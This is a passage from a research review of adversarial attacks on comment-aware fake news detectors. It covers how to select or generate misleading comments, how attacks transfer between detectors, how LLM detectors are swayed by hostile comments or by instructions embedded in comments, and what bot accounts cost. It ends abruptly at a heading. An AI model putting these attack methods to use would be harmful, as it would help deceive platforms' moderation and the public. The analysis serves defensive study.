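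CopyCat picks its comment at random, and a more careful choice should do better. *Adversarial Analysis of Fake News Detectors*, a short workshop abstract, describes an early attempt at choosing more carefully. It sorts articles and comments into topics, measures the distances between them, and looks for genuine comments that could sway dEFEND. In preliminary tests, these comments usually did better than its own version of CopyCat.

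Koren, Underwood and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fake News Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*, added a direct measure of what a comment does. They define the influence of a comment on the article it came from, which amounts to

influence = p(false, with this comment alone) − p(false, with no comments)

where p is the detector's probability that the article is false. In an invented example, a detector gives a true story a 30% probability of being false without comments and 18% with one particular comment. The comment's influence is −0.12, and it becomes a candidate for promoting a false story elsewhere. To demote a true story, the attacker would look for comments under false stories with positive influence. The attacker can also set a threshold and keep only the comments with the strongest effect.

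Koren and colleagues tried two kinds of candidate comments: topic-specific ones, taken from articles on themes similar to the target's, and generic ones, which had little to do with even their own articles. The attacker adds a single comment to the target. Because a person wrote the comment, it lacks the marks of generated text. Koren and colleagues report that these marks identify synthetic comments with 99% accuracy.

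The attack was tested on GossipCop and PolitiFact against dEFEND, TextCNN and RoBERTa, a language model pre-trained on general text. It matched or beat CopyCat and MALCOM in nearly all cases. Topic-specific comments worked particularly well for promotion, and both kinds of comment worked better on posts without existing comments. In these tests, an attack succeeds only if it changes the verdict from right to wrong, so doing nothing scores zero.

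This comparison is evidence against the idea that an effective attack needs a purpose-built generator. The 2024 abstract ranks the methods but gives no success rates, so it doesn't establish how often a single genuine comment works. Koren, Underwood and colleagues (2025) followed the abstract with a journal article of the same title.

The number of candidates also affects the comparison. Koren and colleagues select several comments for each target, partly to raise the chance of success. If each of ten comments had an independent 20% chance of changing a verdict, the chance of at least one working would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Trying them on the real detector would take repeated queries, which they want to limit. Le and colleagues chose among MALCOM's comments by relevance, which gave it no such advantage.

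TextCNN, with an accuracy of 69%, was the easiest detector to mislead. RoBERTa and dEFEND were both more than 80% accurate, but dEFEND was harder to mislead. Two accurate detectors can therefore differ in resistance, and the weakness isn't confined to poor detectors like those in the MALCOM tests. Co-attention may explain dEFEND's advantage. The attacker measures a comment's influence under one article and then uses the comment under another, but dEFEND weights a comment according to the article it accompanies. In a detector that simply averages comments, the comment contributes the same vector wherever it appears.

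In the MALCOM tests, the same advantage appeared only on PHEME. On GossipCop, MALCOM did slightly better against dEFEND than against TextCNN (91% vs. 88%).

In *A New Attack Surface*, Ahmed and Spezzano (2026) measure the influence of individual words instead of whole comments. They use SHAP, which estimates how much each input adds to a model's output in combination with the others, to find the words that push a detector towards "real" or "fake". A large language model then writes a plausible comment around those words. Ahmed and Spezzano describe the results against dEFEND, TextCNN and RoBERTa as competitive with MALCOM, CopyCat and attacks that retrieve genuine comments, with higher success rates. Their method replaces MALCOM's specially trained generator with a general-purpose one, but the attacker still needs a detector they can examine.

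### How far the attacks transfer

An attack transfers when comments prepared against one detector also mislead another. Le and colleagues tested this between detectors with different designs but the same training data, and their results suggest that the shared data accounted for much of the transfer.

On PHEME, MALCOM succeeded 89% of the time against the recurrent network, which had the same design as the substitute, and equally often against the convolutional network, TextCNN and the reduced CSI, which had other designs. If transfer depended mainly on similar design, MALCOM should have succeeded most often against the recurrent network. On GossipCop it did, with 96% against the recurrent network and 88% to 94% against the rest, but the differences are modest.

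An example from Le and colleagues suggests what kind of quirk detectors trained on the same data can share. MALCOM's comment on an article about why Hollywood had stopped casting the actress Renée Zellweger complains about a "season", and UniTrigger's optimised phrase contains the same word. Both methods had learned from the same substitute detector, which had probably picked up a link in GossipCop between talk of television seasons and true stories. One example can't show how common such shortcuts are.

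Copied comments may depend on shared data even more. CopyCat takes its comments from the training set, and every target detector in the tests had trained on that set. The detectors had therefore already trained on these comments, or at least on the articles they belonged to, paired with the verdict the attacker wanted. The same comments would be new to a platform's detector trained on other records, and CopyCat might not reach 74% against it.

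Even with shared data, success against a substitute is a poor guide to success against other detectors. UniTrigger scored 93% and 95% in the white-box tests but averaged 77% in the black-box tests, only about three points above the copied comments it started from. Against TextCNN on GossipCop, the optimised phrase made those comments slightly less effective. HotFlip, which replaces one important word in a copied comment, scored 80% against the substitute on GossipCop, lower than UniTrigger. But it beat UniTrigger in nine of the ten black-box comparisons, with an average of 82%.

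It is less clear why MALCOM transfers better, but the reason may be that it writes whole comments in the style of the dataset. These comments may contain several weak signs of a true story that any detector trained on the same data would learn, while a short trigger phrase exploits the peculiarities of one network. Le and colleagues credit MALCOM's strong white-box results to learning from many articles instead of attacking one comment at a time. That is a less likely explanation for its transfer, because UniTrigger also learns from many examples and transferred worst of all.

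Koren and colleagues tested substitutes with more designs, again giving the attacker access to the datasets. They chose comments by their influence on RoBERTa, TextCNN and a recurrent network, then tried them on dEFEND, TextCNN and RoBERTa. In nearly all cases, success was comparable to or higher than that of CopyCat and MALCOM. Two research groups have now reported evidence of transfer between designs, and this work extends it to a pre-trained language model. Neither group tested a target trained on different data from the substitute.

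A fairly simple experiment could measure how much the attack depends on shared training data. Researchers could split the GossipCop training set into two halves of about 2,150 articles, train the substitute and the generator on one and the targets on the other, and increase the overlap step by step. A harder version would prepare comments on GossipCop and test them on detectors trained on PHEME. If the success rate stayed near 89% with no overlap, keeping training data private would do little to protect a platform. If it fell towards the 54% baseline, an outsider's main difficulty would be getting data like the platform's.

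## Comments written by language models

A general-purpose language model can write a plausible comment about almost any news post, given only the post's text. Le and colleagues trained MALCOM against a substitute detector, but an attacker using a general-purpose model doesn't have to build a substitute or obtain data like the platform's.

Because these comments don't target any particular detector's weakness, they work only if detectors respond badly to plausible comments in general. Detectors often do in experiments, but the measured effects are smaller than those reported for MALCOM, and some of the damage seems to have little to do with what the comments argue.

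### Thirteen ways to change the comments

Wan and colleagues tested thirteen manipulations on their ten datasets. When a manipulation required generating text, they used the small open model Mistral-7B. They gave it a short instruction and the text to work from, and did not train it against a detector.

Deleting half the comments under a post and repeating one comment five times are the two manipulations that need no language model. In four others, Mistral rewrites existing comments, for example by reversing their stance. In the remaining seven, it writes new comments, five per post and at most 30 words each. The prompt for one of these only requests comments, while the other six also include an aim, such as supporting the post, opposing it, or vouching for it as its publisher might.

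Someone with an ordinary account can repeat a comment or add new ones, but can't delete or reword other people's comments. The table separates these two groups of manipulations and shows the largest relative fall in F1 within each kind, averaged over the ten datasets. HYPHEN and GET are detectors that represent posts and comments as graphs.

| Manipulation | Open to an outsider? | dEFEND | HYPHEN | GET | BERT | DeBERTa |
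|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete half the comments | No | 5.5% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Reword existing comments | No | 9.8% | 4.6% | 2.1% | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| Repeat one comment | Yes | 12.2% | 10.0% | 2.8% | 7.0% | 6.8% |
| Add generated comments | Yes | 14.4% | 7.2% | 2.8% | 11.8% | 11.1% |

When Mistral wrote comments as the post's publisher, dEFEND's average F1 fell by 14.4%, or about 11 points, from 76.4 before the attack. The average includes hate speech and sarcasm datasets, so the result isn't only about misinformation.

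For each of the five detectors, an outsider could carry out the most damaging manipulation. Attackers therefore lose little by being unable to delete or edit other people's comments.

The language model itself accounts for only part of the 14.4% drop. Repeating a single comment lowered dEFEND's performance by 12.2%, and it lowered HYPHEN's more than any generated comments did. Generated comments did clearly more harm than repetition only against BERT and DeBERTa. Wan and colleagues point out that a platform could easily catch repeated comments by matching their text, so the main practical advantage of a language model may be that its comments differ from one another.

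Combining manipulations lowered accuracy more than using one alone. BERT's accuracy fell by up to 21.8% and DeBERTa's by up to 20.9%, while the other detectors' accuracy fell only slightly more than it had under the most effective single manipulation. Wan and colleagues tried three combinations: the generated comments, the reworded ones, and both together. They don't say which produced the 21.8% drop. Two of the three involve rewording other people's comments, so the figure doesn't show what an outsider could achieve.

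Even the results for added comments may overstate what an attacker can do. Wan and colleagues define a manipulation as a function that turns one set of comments into another. That definition would fit either adding five comments to a discussion or replacing the discussion with them, but an outsider can only add comments.

### Why untuned comments work

Comments that Mistral wrote with no hostile aim lowered dEFEND's F1 by 13.0%. The six versions with a hostile aim lowered it by 13.0–14.4%, so most of the damage came from the presence of generated comments rather than from the instruction to deceive.

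The most likely explanation is that the detectors had learned from human-written comments, and generated comments differ from those in ways that cause the detectors to make errors. For example, Wan and colleagues found that generated comments were closer in meaning to the post than the original comments were, perhaps because people often go off topic. In dEFEND, co-attention could give these more relevant comments extra weight.

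BERT and DeBERTa have a simpler weakness. In Wan and colleagues' formula, these detectors add up the comment vectors and append the total to the post's vector. No learned weight reduces the influence of an odd comment, and the total isn't divided by the number of comments. If a post has three comments and someone adds five similar ones, the total grows to nearly three times its size while the post's vector stays the same.

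GET was the hardest to mislead and was also more accurate than dEFEND on all seven misinformation datasets. Wan and colleagues suggest that the graph structure makes it more robust. It may also just depend less on comments. Deleting half of them lowered GET's F1 by 1.2% and dEFEND's by 5.5%.

For a developer, the more useful comparison is between what comments add in normal conditions and what they cost under attack. Comments raised BERT's accuracy by 0.78% on average, and publisher-style comments lowered it by 9.6%. Ignoring comments would cost BERT about 0.77% of its accuracy, so the break-even share of attacked posts is

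0.0077 / 0.096 ≈ 8%

If hostile comments reached more than about 8% of posts, BERT would do better without comments. For DeBERTa, the threshold is about 6%. Both figures assume that attackers choose posts at random. Attackers who concentrate on important stories could do serious harm at much lower rates.

Generated comments also made the detectors' confidence less reliable. A detector is well calibrated if, among the posts on which it is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. To measure how far a detector departs from this, researchers group its verdicts by confidence and average the gaps between each group's average confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. Manipulated comments increased this measure, called expected calibration error, by up to 21.6%. A platform that sends only doubtful cases to human reviewers would then miss the mistakes the detector made confidently.

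An attacker can't tell from an average fall in F1 whether a particular post will get the desired verdict. Wan and colleagues count mistakes in both directions together, so comments that cause errors both ways can score as well as comments that push verdicts the way the attacker wants. The accuracy figures do set a minimum for how many verdicts changed. Publisher-style comments lowered dEFEND's accuracy by 11.4%, so on average they must have reversed at least 11.4% of its correct verdicts, and more if they also corrected some mistakes. MALCOM's reported rates were much higher, but they were measured against weaker detectors and on posts with no other comments.

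### Distorted facts, faulty logic and emotion

*Group-Adaptive Adversarial Learning for Robust Fake News Detection Against Malicious Comments* (Tong, Gong and colleagues, 2025; later retitled CogniDir) examines whether some kinds of argument mislead detectors more than others. It uses three language models to write three types of comment. Fact distortion adds invented details, such as figures, to make a claim sound well informed. Logical confusion draws a conclusion that the facts don't support. Emotional manipulation relies on fear, conspiracy theories and personal anecdotes.

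Tong and colleagues didn't tune these comments either. They fixed their instructions before generating the comments in bulk, and they didn't choose between versions by how well they fooled a detector. Two annotators checked 540 comments and accepted 90.6% as relevant, natural and true to their type, though a comment could pass even if it was only weakly misleading.

Before Tong and colleagues trained their own detector to resist attacks, fact distortion had a success rate of 0.206 against it, compared with 0.241 for logical confusion and 0.283 for emotional manipulation. They suggest that the surrounding text helps the detector discount a false detail, while emotional comments change the tone of the whole discussion.

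These rates overstate the effect of the added comments. Averaged over the three types, the success rate was 0.145 with no added comments and 0.287 with three. Adding no comments should change no verdicts, so something else in the test was changing them, such as a difference between the two sets of comments being compared. Three hostile comments raised the rate by 0.142, about half the final figure.

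The test sets are also small, with 182 posts in Weibo16, 296 in Weibo20 and 55 in RumourEval. By a rough calculation, the standard error of each average (the typical size of its chance variation) is about 0.026. The gap between emotional manipulation and fact distortion is about twice what chance would typically produce, and the gaps between neighbouring types are no larger than chance would produce. But the order of the three types is the same on the larger validation sets, where the detector's accuracy early in training was 0.82 under fact distortion, 0.69 under logical confusion and 0.59 under emotional manipulation. Emotional comments are probably the most effective of the three against this detector, but the evidence for ranking the other two is weaker.

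Tong and colleagues also attacked other detectors. The table shows F1 before and after the attack for five of these and for their own detector, listed as CogniDir.

| Detector | Weibo16 | Weibo20 | RumourEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| dEFEND | 0.902 → 0.727 | 0.884 → 0.557 | 0.648 → 0.407 |
| Dual-CAN | 0.895 → 0.366 | 0.872 → 0.436 | 0.628 → 0.377 |
| GenFEND | 0.915 → 0.578 | 0.892 → 0.640 | 0.662 → 0.456 |
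| L-Defense | 0.882 → 0.706 | 0.860 → 0.666 | 0.610 → 0.343 |
| ARG | 0.884 → 0.619 | 0.812 → 0.576 | 0.712 → 0.440 |
| CogniDir | 0.955 → 0.792 | 0.936 → 0.728 | 0.822 → 0.552 |

Repeated runs suggest that chance in training doesn't explain these falls. Over three runs on Weibo16, GenFEND's score under attack averaged 0.577, with a standard deviation of 0.025. The attack worked for both demotion and promotion, so GenFEND's own generated comments evidently didn't dilute the hostile ones enough to protect it. Co-attention alone doesn't protect a detector either, since Dual-CAN, which uses it as dEFEND does, had the largest falls on both Weibo datasets.

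dEFEND lost 37% of its F1 on Weibo20 and on RumourEval, far more than the 14.4% that Wan and colleagues measured. The amount of hostile material may account for much of the difference. Test posts had six comments each, and in one of the settings that Tong and colleagues describe, every comment under a post is hostile. An outsider could usually do that only on a new post, so the fall would probably be smaller in a longer discussion.

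### Language models as detectors

A language model can also serve as the detector, prompted with the post and its comments to classify the news as real or fake. It needs no training on fact-checked posts and no separate rule for combining the comments, since it reads them all as one text.

Wan and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and ChatGPT as detectors against manipulated comments. Most of the manipulations hardly changed the detectors' accuracy, and some raised it. When Mistral-7B reversed the stance of existing comments, ChatGPT's accuracy improved by 5.3%.

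The explanation is that they had little accuracy to lose. With comments, ChatGPT was right on only 36.8% of GossipCop posts and 35.5% of PHEME posts, worse than tossing a coin. Suppose a detector that chooses between two verdicts is right on a share a of posts, and an attack reverses a share r of its verdicts, whether right or wrong. Its new accuracy is

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r = a + r(1 − 2a)

If the attack reverses 20% of a detector's verdicts, accuracy of 90% falls to 74%. Accuracy of 50% doesn't change, because the attack corrects as many verdicts as it spoils, and accuracy of 37% rises to about 42%. Stable accuracy therefore doesn't show that a poor detector resists the attack.

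Generated comments did affect ChatGPT, lowering its F1 by up to 13.1%, although its accuracy fell by at most 2.6%. This would happen if the comments pushed ChatGPT towards giving one verdict more often, so that new mistakes on one kind of post roughly cancelled out new successes on the other.

In tests by Tong and colleagues, the language model Qwen2.5-32B had an F1 of 0.831 on Weibo16 before the attack, not far below the specialised detectors. Hostile comments reduced it to 0.282. The F1 of Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, fell only from 0.322 to 0.291, again because it was already so low.

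Qwen's score of 0.282 under attack is lower than the score of about 0.49 that tossing a coin would give on the Weibo16 test set, which has 112 true posts and 70 false ones. Tong and colleagues use macro-F1, the average of the F1 for true posts and the F1 for false posts. Labeling every post false would score 0.278, the average of an F1 of 0.556 on false posts and zero on true ones. Qwen's score is almost the same, which suggests that the comments may have led it to label nearly every post false. That would help someone discredit true news but not promote a hoax.

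Qwen's score fell much less with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable word. The main tests used a temperature of 0.2, a setting that allows some randomness in the choice of each word. With greedy decoding, the score fell from 0.805 to 0.495, which is roughly chance. Qwen still lost nearly all its ability to tell true posts from false ones, but it no longer did worse than chance, as it had in the main tests.

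Tong and colleagues conclude that the choice of decoding makes little difference overall, because it changed the scores of the four language models they tested by an average of only 0.004 on Weibo16. But rises and falls cancel out in that average. The average size of the change, ignoring direction, is 0.08, and Qwen's score under attack changed by 0.213. The finding that hostile comments can badly mislead a capable language model holds under both decoding settings, but the size of the fall on Weibo16 depends on which setting is used.

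Comments may also carry instructions aimed at the detector's language model because, as Wei and colleagues explain, the model reads its task and the untrusted text together.

Qwen2.5-32B, released in 2024, is the newest model that either group tested as a detector. Attackers and platforms now have access to much more capable models. A newer detector might correctly treat a frightening anecdote as no evidence about the story above it. But attackers could also use newer models to write comments that are harder to dismiss, and Wei and colleagues warn that language models used as judges can give too much credit to fluent but unsound reasoning. Even Ahmed and Spezzano tested their 2026 attack on older detector designs.

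Wei and colleagues call for more tests in which the attacker can't see inside the detector, gets little feedback and has a small budget. Untuned comments already meet the first two conditions, because the attacker needs neither the detector's parameters nor its responses. Whether they fit a small budget depends more on the accounts that post them than on the writing.

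## Cheap accounts and coordinated campaigns

One account could post all six of the hostile comments that change the toy detector's verdict. A detector that weighs comments by their wording alone, as dEFEND does, would give the same verdict whether one account or six posted them. Attackers need more accounts mainly because the platform may limit how often each account can post and suspend accounts it finds suspicious.

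### What more accounts provide

Extra accounts let an attacker post more comments before any one account stands out. This matters most in long discussions, where changing the detector's verdict takes more hostile comments. Extra accounts also make the comments look independent. Six complaints about a story are more convincing from six apparent strangers than from one account that seems to hold a grudge. A detector such as CSI, which scores the accounts involved, may also respond to that difference.

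An attacker who registers accounts in advance can also comment within minutes of publication, when a single comment has the most influence. The attacker can cheaply replace any account the platform suspends.

A campaign is coordinated when its accounts follow a common plan, however many accounts there are. Six accounts that comment on the same story within ten minutes, each raising a different objection, are coordinated. A thousand bots that like whatever their seller's customers pay for are not, because they have no common plan. Coordination can make a small number of accounts more convincing, but it also leaves patterns that investigators can look for.

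Accounts also differ in who runs them. Software controls a social bot completely. A person registers a part-automated account, often called a cyborg, and shares control of it with software. Crowd workers post for pay from their own accounts, which usually have a believable history. Bots are the cheapest and crowd workers the most expensive, so an attacker has to decide whether a believable history is worth paying for.

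### A simulated campaign of bots, cyborgs and crowd workers

Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023) tested this choice in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, using accounts that shared posts but did not comment on them. They attacked graph neural networks, which represent accounts and news posts as points in a network and link each account to the posts it has shared. To judge a post, such a detector combines information about the post, the accounts that shared it, and the other posts those accounts shared. A false story can therefore look more trustworthy if the accounts that shared it have mostly shared real news.

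The attacker can exploit this directly, by having an account share the target post, or indirectly, by having an account that already shared the target post go on to share others. The main tests used the indirect method because it is less conspicuous. The attacker could only add shares, not remove them, because a platform may keep a record of deleted shares.

Wang and colleagues drew the accounts from Twitter data on PolitiFact and GossipCop stories. Accounts that had shared only one news post represented new bots, and accounts with more than ten shares represented cyborgs. Accounts with more than 20 shares, all of real news, represented crowd workers. Each group had its own budget. There were many bots, which could each make one new share, and a few crowd workers, who could each make five.

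| Account type | Cost and influence | PolitiFact budget | GossipCop budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | Low | 100 accounts, 1 share each | 1,000 accounts, 1 share each |
| Cyborgs | Moderate | 50 accounts, 3 shares each | 500 accounts, 3 shares each |
| Crowd workers | High | 20 accounts, 5 shares each | 100 accounts, 5 shares each |

A program controlled each group and learned by trial and error which shares to make. It received a reward of +1 when a substitute detector misjudged the target and −1 otherwise. Wang and colleagues assumed the attacker knew which type of graph network the platform used and could see the whole network of accounts and posts, but not the detector's parameters. This grey-box attack assumes more knowledge than someone with a few new accounts would normally have.

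### Whether cheap accounts did as well

The next table shows the proportion of false stories that each detector classified as real after a promotion attack. GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE are standard graph network designs. In the column for random shares, accounts shared target posts without a learned strategy.

| Data and detector | Random shares | Bots | Cyborgs | Crowd workers | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
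| PolitiFact, GCN | 45% | 82% | 91% | 86% | 92% |
| PolitiFact, GAT | 14% | 17% | 15% | 8% | 33% |
| PolitiFact, GraphSAGE | 13% | 16% | 18% | 13% | 28% |
| GossipCop, GCN | 28% | 45% | 52% | 42% | 64% |
| GossipCop, GAT | 6% | 14% | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| GossipCop, GraphSAGE | 25% | 23% | 32% | 28% | 36% |

Bots did about as well as the more expensive accounts. The average success rate across these six tests and the six matching tests of demotion was 28% for bots, 32% for cyborgs, 29% for crowd workers and 20% for random shares. Success depended far more on the platform's detector than on the type of account the attacker used. GCN was by far the easiest detector to mislead, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its use of a weighted average, the same kind of rule that makes a simple comment-aware detector easy to sway.

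The bots succeeded partly because there were so many of them. On GossipCop, 1,000 bots had an average success rate of 31% across promotion and demotion, while 100 crowd workers averaged 34% with half as many shares. On those figures, one crowd worker was about as effective as ten bots, so bots would be cheaper for the same effect if a crowd worker cost more than ten times as much as a bot.

Wang and colleagues also compared the account types at equal budgets, and crowd workers did best against all three detectors. They attribute this to the workers' stronger influence and their links to real news. But they increased each budget by adding accounts, and each crowd worker could make five times as many shares as a bot. If equal budgets meant equal numbers of accounts, the crowd workers' advantage may come largely from making more shares.

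The simulated bots were also better established than real throwaway accounts would be. They were existing Twitter accounts that had shared one news story. The detector's information about them came from their past tweets, which a newly registered account would not have.

Using all three types together raised the average to 40%, but the experiment can't separate the benefit of coordination from the benefit of making more shares. Each group had its own budget, so the combined attack could make up to 350 new shares on PolitiFact, while no single group could make more than 150.

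The attacks with lower success rates may have had little effect. Wang and colleagues define the success rate as the share of all targets that the detector misjudges, which would include any posts it already misjudged before the attack. GAT was wrong on 14% of PolitiFact posts without an attack, so the 8% to 17% success rates of single account types against it could consist mostly of errors it already made. The success rates against GCN are too high to be explained this way.

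The detectors' verdicts were easier to change on posts with few shares, just as they are on posts with few comments. Against GCN, ten crowd workers succeeded on 30% of false PolitiFact stories with fewer than ten shares, but on only 6% of those with 100 or more. Verdicts were also easier to change when the detector had been unsure. Against GAT, attacks on false PolitiFact stories succeeded 33% of the time in these cases and 18% of the time in the rest.

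Later researchers assume the attacker knows less. *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors* (2024) simulates sharing in a way meant to work on detectors that build their graphs differently. It beat the method of Wang and colleagues, which performed poorly in the same tests because it had too many possible shares to search. *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information* (2025) again gives groups of malicious accounts different levels of influence, but against black-box detectors. *Bots Shield Fake News*, a 2024 conference paper by Lanjun Wang and colleagues cited in *A Survey of Datasets for Information Diffusion Tasks* (2024), also concerns attacks on detectors that use engagement.

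These experiments suggest that an attacker can make up for weak accounts by using more of them, but they don't measure the effect of hostile comments. A share affects a graph-based detector through the account's links to other stories, whereas an account's history gives the attacker no advantage against a comment-aware detector that uses only the comments' wording.

### What accounts and comments cost

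Most platforms text new users a code to confirm their phone number. Sellers get around this by receiving the codes on large banks of SIM cards or on virtual numbers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries.

Verifying an account cost an average of $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.11 for TikTok over the year to July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Prices varied more by country than by platform, averaging $0.08 with a Russian phone number, $0.10 with a British one and $0.26 with an American one, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification. A Facebook account registered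 in one country can comment on news in another, so an attacker can usually choose a country where verification is cheap.

Attackers can also buy ready-made accounts. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports average prices of 0.8 euro cents on Instagram, 1.3 on X and 8.6 on Facebook. The study, for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, is the sixth in a series in which researchers buy fake engagement for their own posts and watch how platforms respond.

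Bought comments cost a few cents each at most. Between September and November 2025, the researchers bought engagement on seven platforms. They received 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views from 30,011 accounts, for a stated total of €252. They give the same total for a separate test with advertisements, so the price per comment is uncertain. In the advertising test, €121 bought 17,442 comments, or about 0.7 cents each. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which €10 bought about 200 comments, or five cents each.

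Comments have been cheap to buy for years. NATO StratCom COE's *How social media companies are failing to combat inauthentic behaviour online* describes the first test in the series, in 2019, in which €300 bought 3,530 comments along with tens of thousands of likes and views. Four in five of the purchases were still online four weeks later.

Five weeks after the 2025 purchases, platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts involved, up from 13% in the 2024 test. Removal rates differed widely between platforms.

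| Platform | Accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |

Removing an account doesn't always remove its engagement. On VKontakte, a Russian social network, engagement from deleted accounts stayed online, and on Bluesky all of the engagement remained even though more than half the accounts were gone. These figures combine comments with likes, shares and follows, so they don't show how long comments alone stay online. But if a comment remains after its account is suspended and the detector still uses it, the suspension won't undo the attack.

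Delivery was also slow for an attack on a new post. Sellers delivered only about 76.5% of the orders within 72 hours, down from about 96% in 2024. A platform that judges posts within a few hours might reach a verdict before most of the bought comments arrive. Attackers who control their own accounts can avoid this delay and choose the exact wording, which matters for an attack that relies on optimised comments.

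Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a program that registered such accounts on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube, though X and Instagram usually required it to pass a test meant to block bots. Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended the accounts the program created.

### The account cost of six comments

The published averages give a rough price for the accounts in the toy example. The table assumes that each of the six hostile comments comes from a newly verified account that the attacker uses once.

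| Basis for the price | Average per verification | Six accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, worldwide | $0.08 | $0.48 |
| X, worldwide | $0.10 | $0.60 |
| All platforms, US numbers | $0.26 | $1.56 |
| All platforms, Japanese numbers | $4.93 | $29.58 |

The accounts would therefore cost about 60 cents on X. Changing a verdict would cost more than that because some verifications fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. An attacker who paid the Meta average for every attempt, including failures, would spend about $2.29 on six accounts at the lower rate and $0.53 at the higher one.

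Removing hostile comments also raises the attacker's costs. If the platform removed half of them before the detector read them, the attacker would need 12 accounts to leave six comments in place. If only half of the attempts then succeeded, the 60 cents on X would become $2.40 per changed verdict.

The price of a verification also doesn't include internet connections that hide the accounts' common origin, the work of running the accounts, or any time spent building a history that makes them look genuine. Building that history could easily cost more than the account. A campaign that used six single-use accounts against each of 1,000 posts would need 6,000 accounts and $600 in verifications on X, before these other expenses. Reusing accounts would save money but make them easier to link to one another.

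Account prices therefore do little to protect a single post. An attacker who knew that six comments would work could afford the accounts to post them almost anywhere. It is harder to estimate what an attacker would spend on finding comments that mislead an unseen detector and on keeping many accounts active while a platform looks for them.

### Botnets and campaigns on record

Real networks have already used language models to post large numbers of replies. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT to write posts. Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase "as an ai language model", which ChatGPT often included when it refused a request, and found that some bots had posted these refusals by accident. Many of these bots linked to the same three suspicious websites, one of which gave the network its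 name, fox8.

Replies made up 36.1% of the average fox8 account's posts, so the network already did much of what a comment attack requires. If each account had written one comment, the network could have put six comments on each of 190 posts. Its accounts followed one another closely and replied to one another far more often than accounts in a comparison group did, but they also replied to people outside the network. Most were more than seven years old, so an account's age was a poor guide to whether a person ran it. Classifiers designed to recognise AI-written text couldn't reliably distinguish the bots from people.

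The fox8 botnet seems to have had a commercial purpose, since it mostly promoted cryptocurrency and suspicious websites. Yang and Menczer found it because its operators carelessly failed to filter out ChatGPT's refusals. A network that removed them could have escaped the same search, so fox8 may not be typical of better-run botnets.

Newer networks of fake accounts seem to place their comments more carefully. Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts, compared older and newer campaigns for Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues and found that fake accounts once posted mainly on their own pages and boosted one another, while newer ones reply to journalists and influencers with comments that fit the topic and tone of the post. Cyabra judged that 22% of 3,622 profiles discussing a Russian drone incursion into Polish airspace in September 2025 were inauthentic. Comment attacks on detectors also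 place relevant comments under other people's posts, but the comments in these campaigns were meant for readers rather than detectors.

The largest recent disclosure came from X in August 2026. Axios (2026), in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, reported that X had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts and found that about 200 of them (0.1%) had posted about AI data centres and energy. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center* describes comic strips, images and text about household electricity prices and strain on local grids.

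Renée DiResta, who used to analyse such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, points out in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that X did not explain what the other 199,800 accounts had done. She cites a reconstruction by Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who found that the network had essentially no audience. Poor reach is common. In six networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 US midterm elections, 592,333 of 705,864 tweets received no likes.

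DiResta warns against treating evidence of effort as evidence of impact. Likes and replies are a reasonable guide to the impact of campaigns aimed at readers, but they would be a poor guide to the impact of a comment attack. A comment with no likes can still count fully in a detector that averages comments, as long as it appears under the targeted post.

Fake engagement can also influence people, which gives campaigns a reason to post comments even if no detector uses them. *Disinformation Spillover* (2024) studied an operation that used bots to inflate engagement with news, and found that the operation increased public attention to political news, including the keywords and sentiment its operators favoured.

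OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the known case closest to an attack on a detector. OpenAI banned two groups of ChatGPT users, probably based in China, who had used the model to write short social media comments. One group often asked for a set number of casual comments with a tight character limit. Some accounts in the connected network on X were created in late 2025 and had few followers and posts, much like throwaway accounts.

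The other group had studied Facebook's rules and detection systems in detail. In internal reports, it recommended using believable everyday personas, keeping backup accounts and separating accounts' activities so that Facebook wouldn't connect them. The operators wanted to keep their accounts running and increase their reach. OpenAI describes no attempt to change how a detector classified a news post. It found little or no engagement with most of the posts it identified.

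Neither researchers nor platforms seem to have documented a campaign that posted comments to change a misinformation detector's verdict. Fox8 promoted websites, the Chinese networks tried to influence political debates, and sellers of engagement supplied whatever their customers ordered.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A comment meant for a detector can look identical to one meant for readers, at least to outsiders. Investigators would need the detector's verdicts from before and after the comments arrived to recognise the attack, and usually only the platform could provide them. X's disclosure in August didn't even include how much engagement the 200 accounts had received.

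A campaign could also mislead a detector by accident. *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* concludes from Weibo data that bots manipulate the sentiment of discussions about false news and can reverse the public's stance. Comment-aware detectors use both sentiment and stance as evidence. If bots praised a false story to win over readers, a detector that treated the praise as genuine could become more likely to classify the story as true.

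## Whether platforms' own systems are exposed

The argument that outsiders can cheaply change real verdicts is based on the premise that some of those verdicts depend on comments. On Meta's platforms and on X, comments help determine which posts get checked, but people decide whether to label them. A hostile comment is therefore more likely to waste reviewers' time or delay a decision than to cause a false label by itself.

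### Meta's use of disbelieving comments

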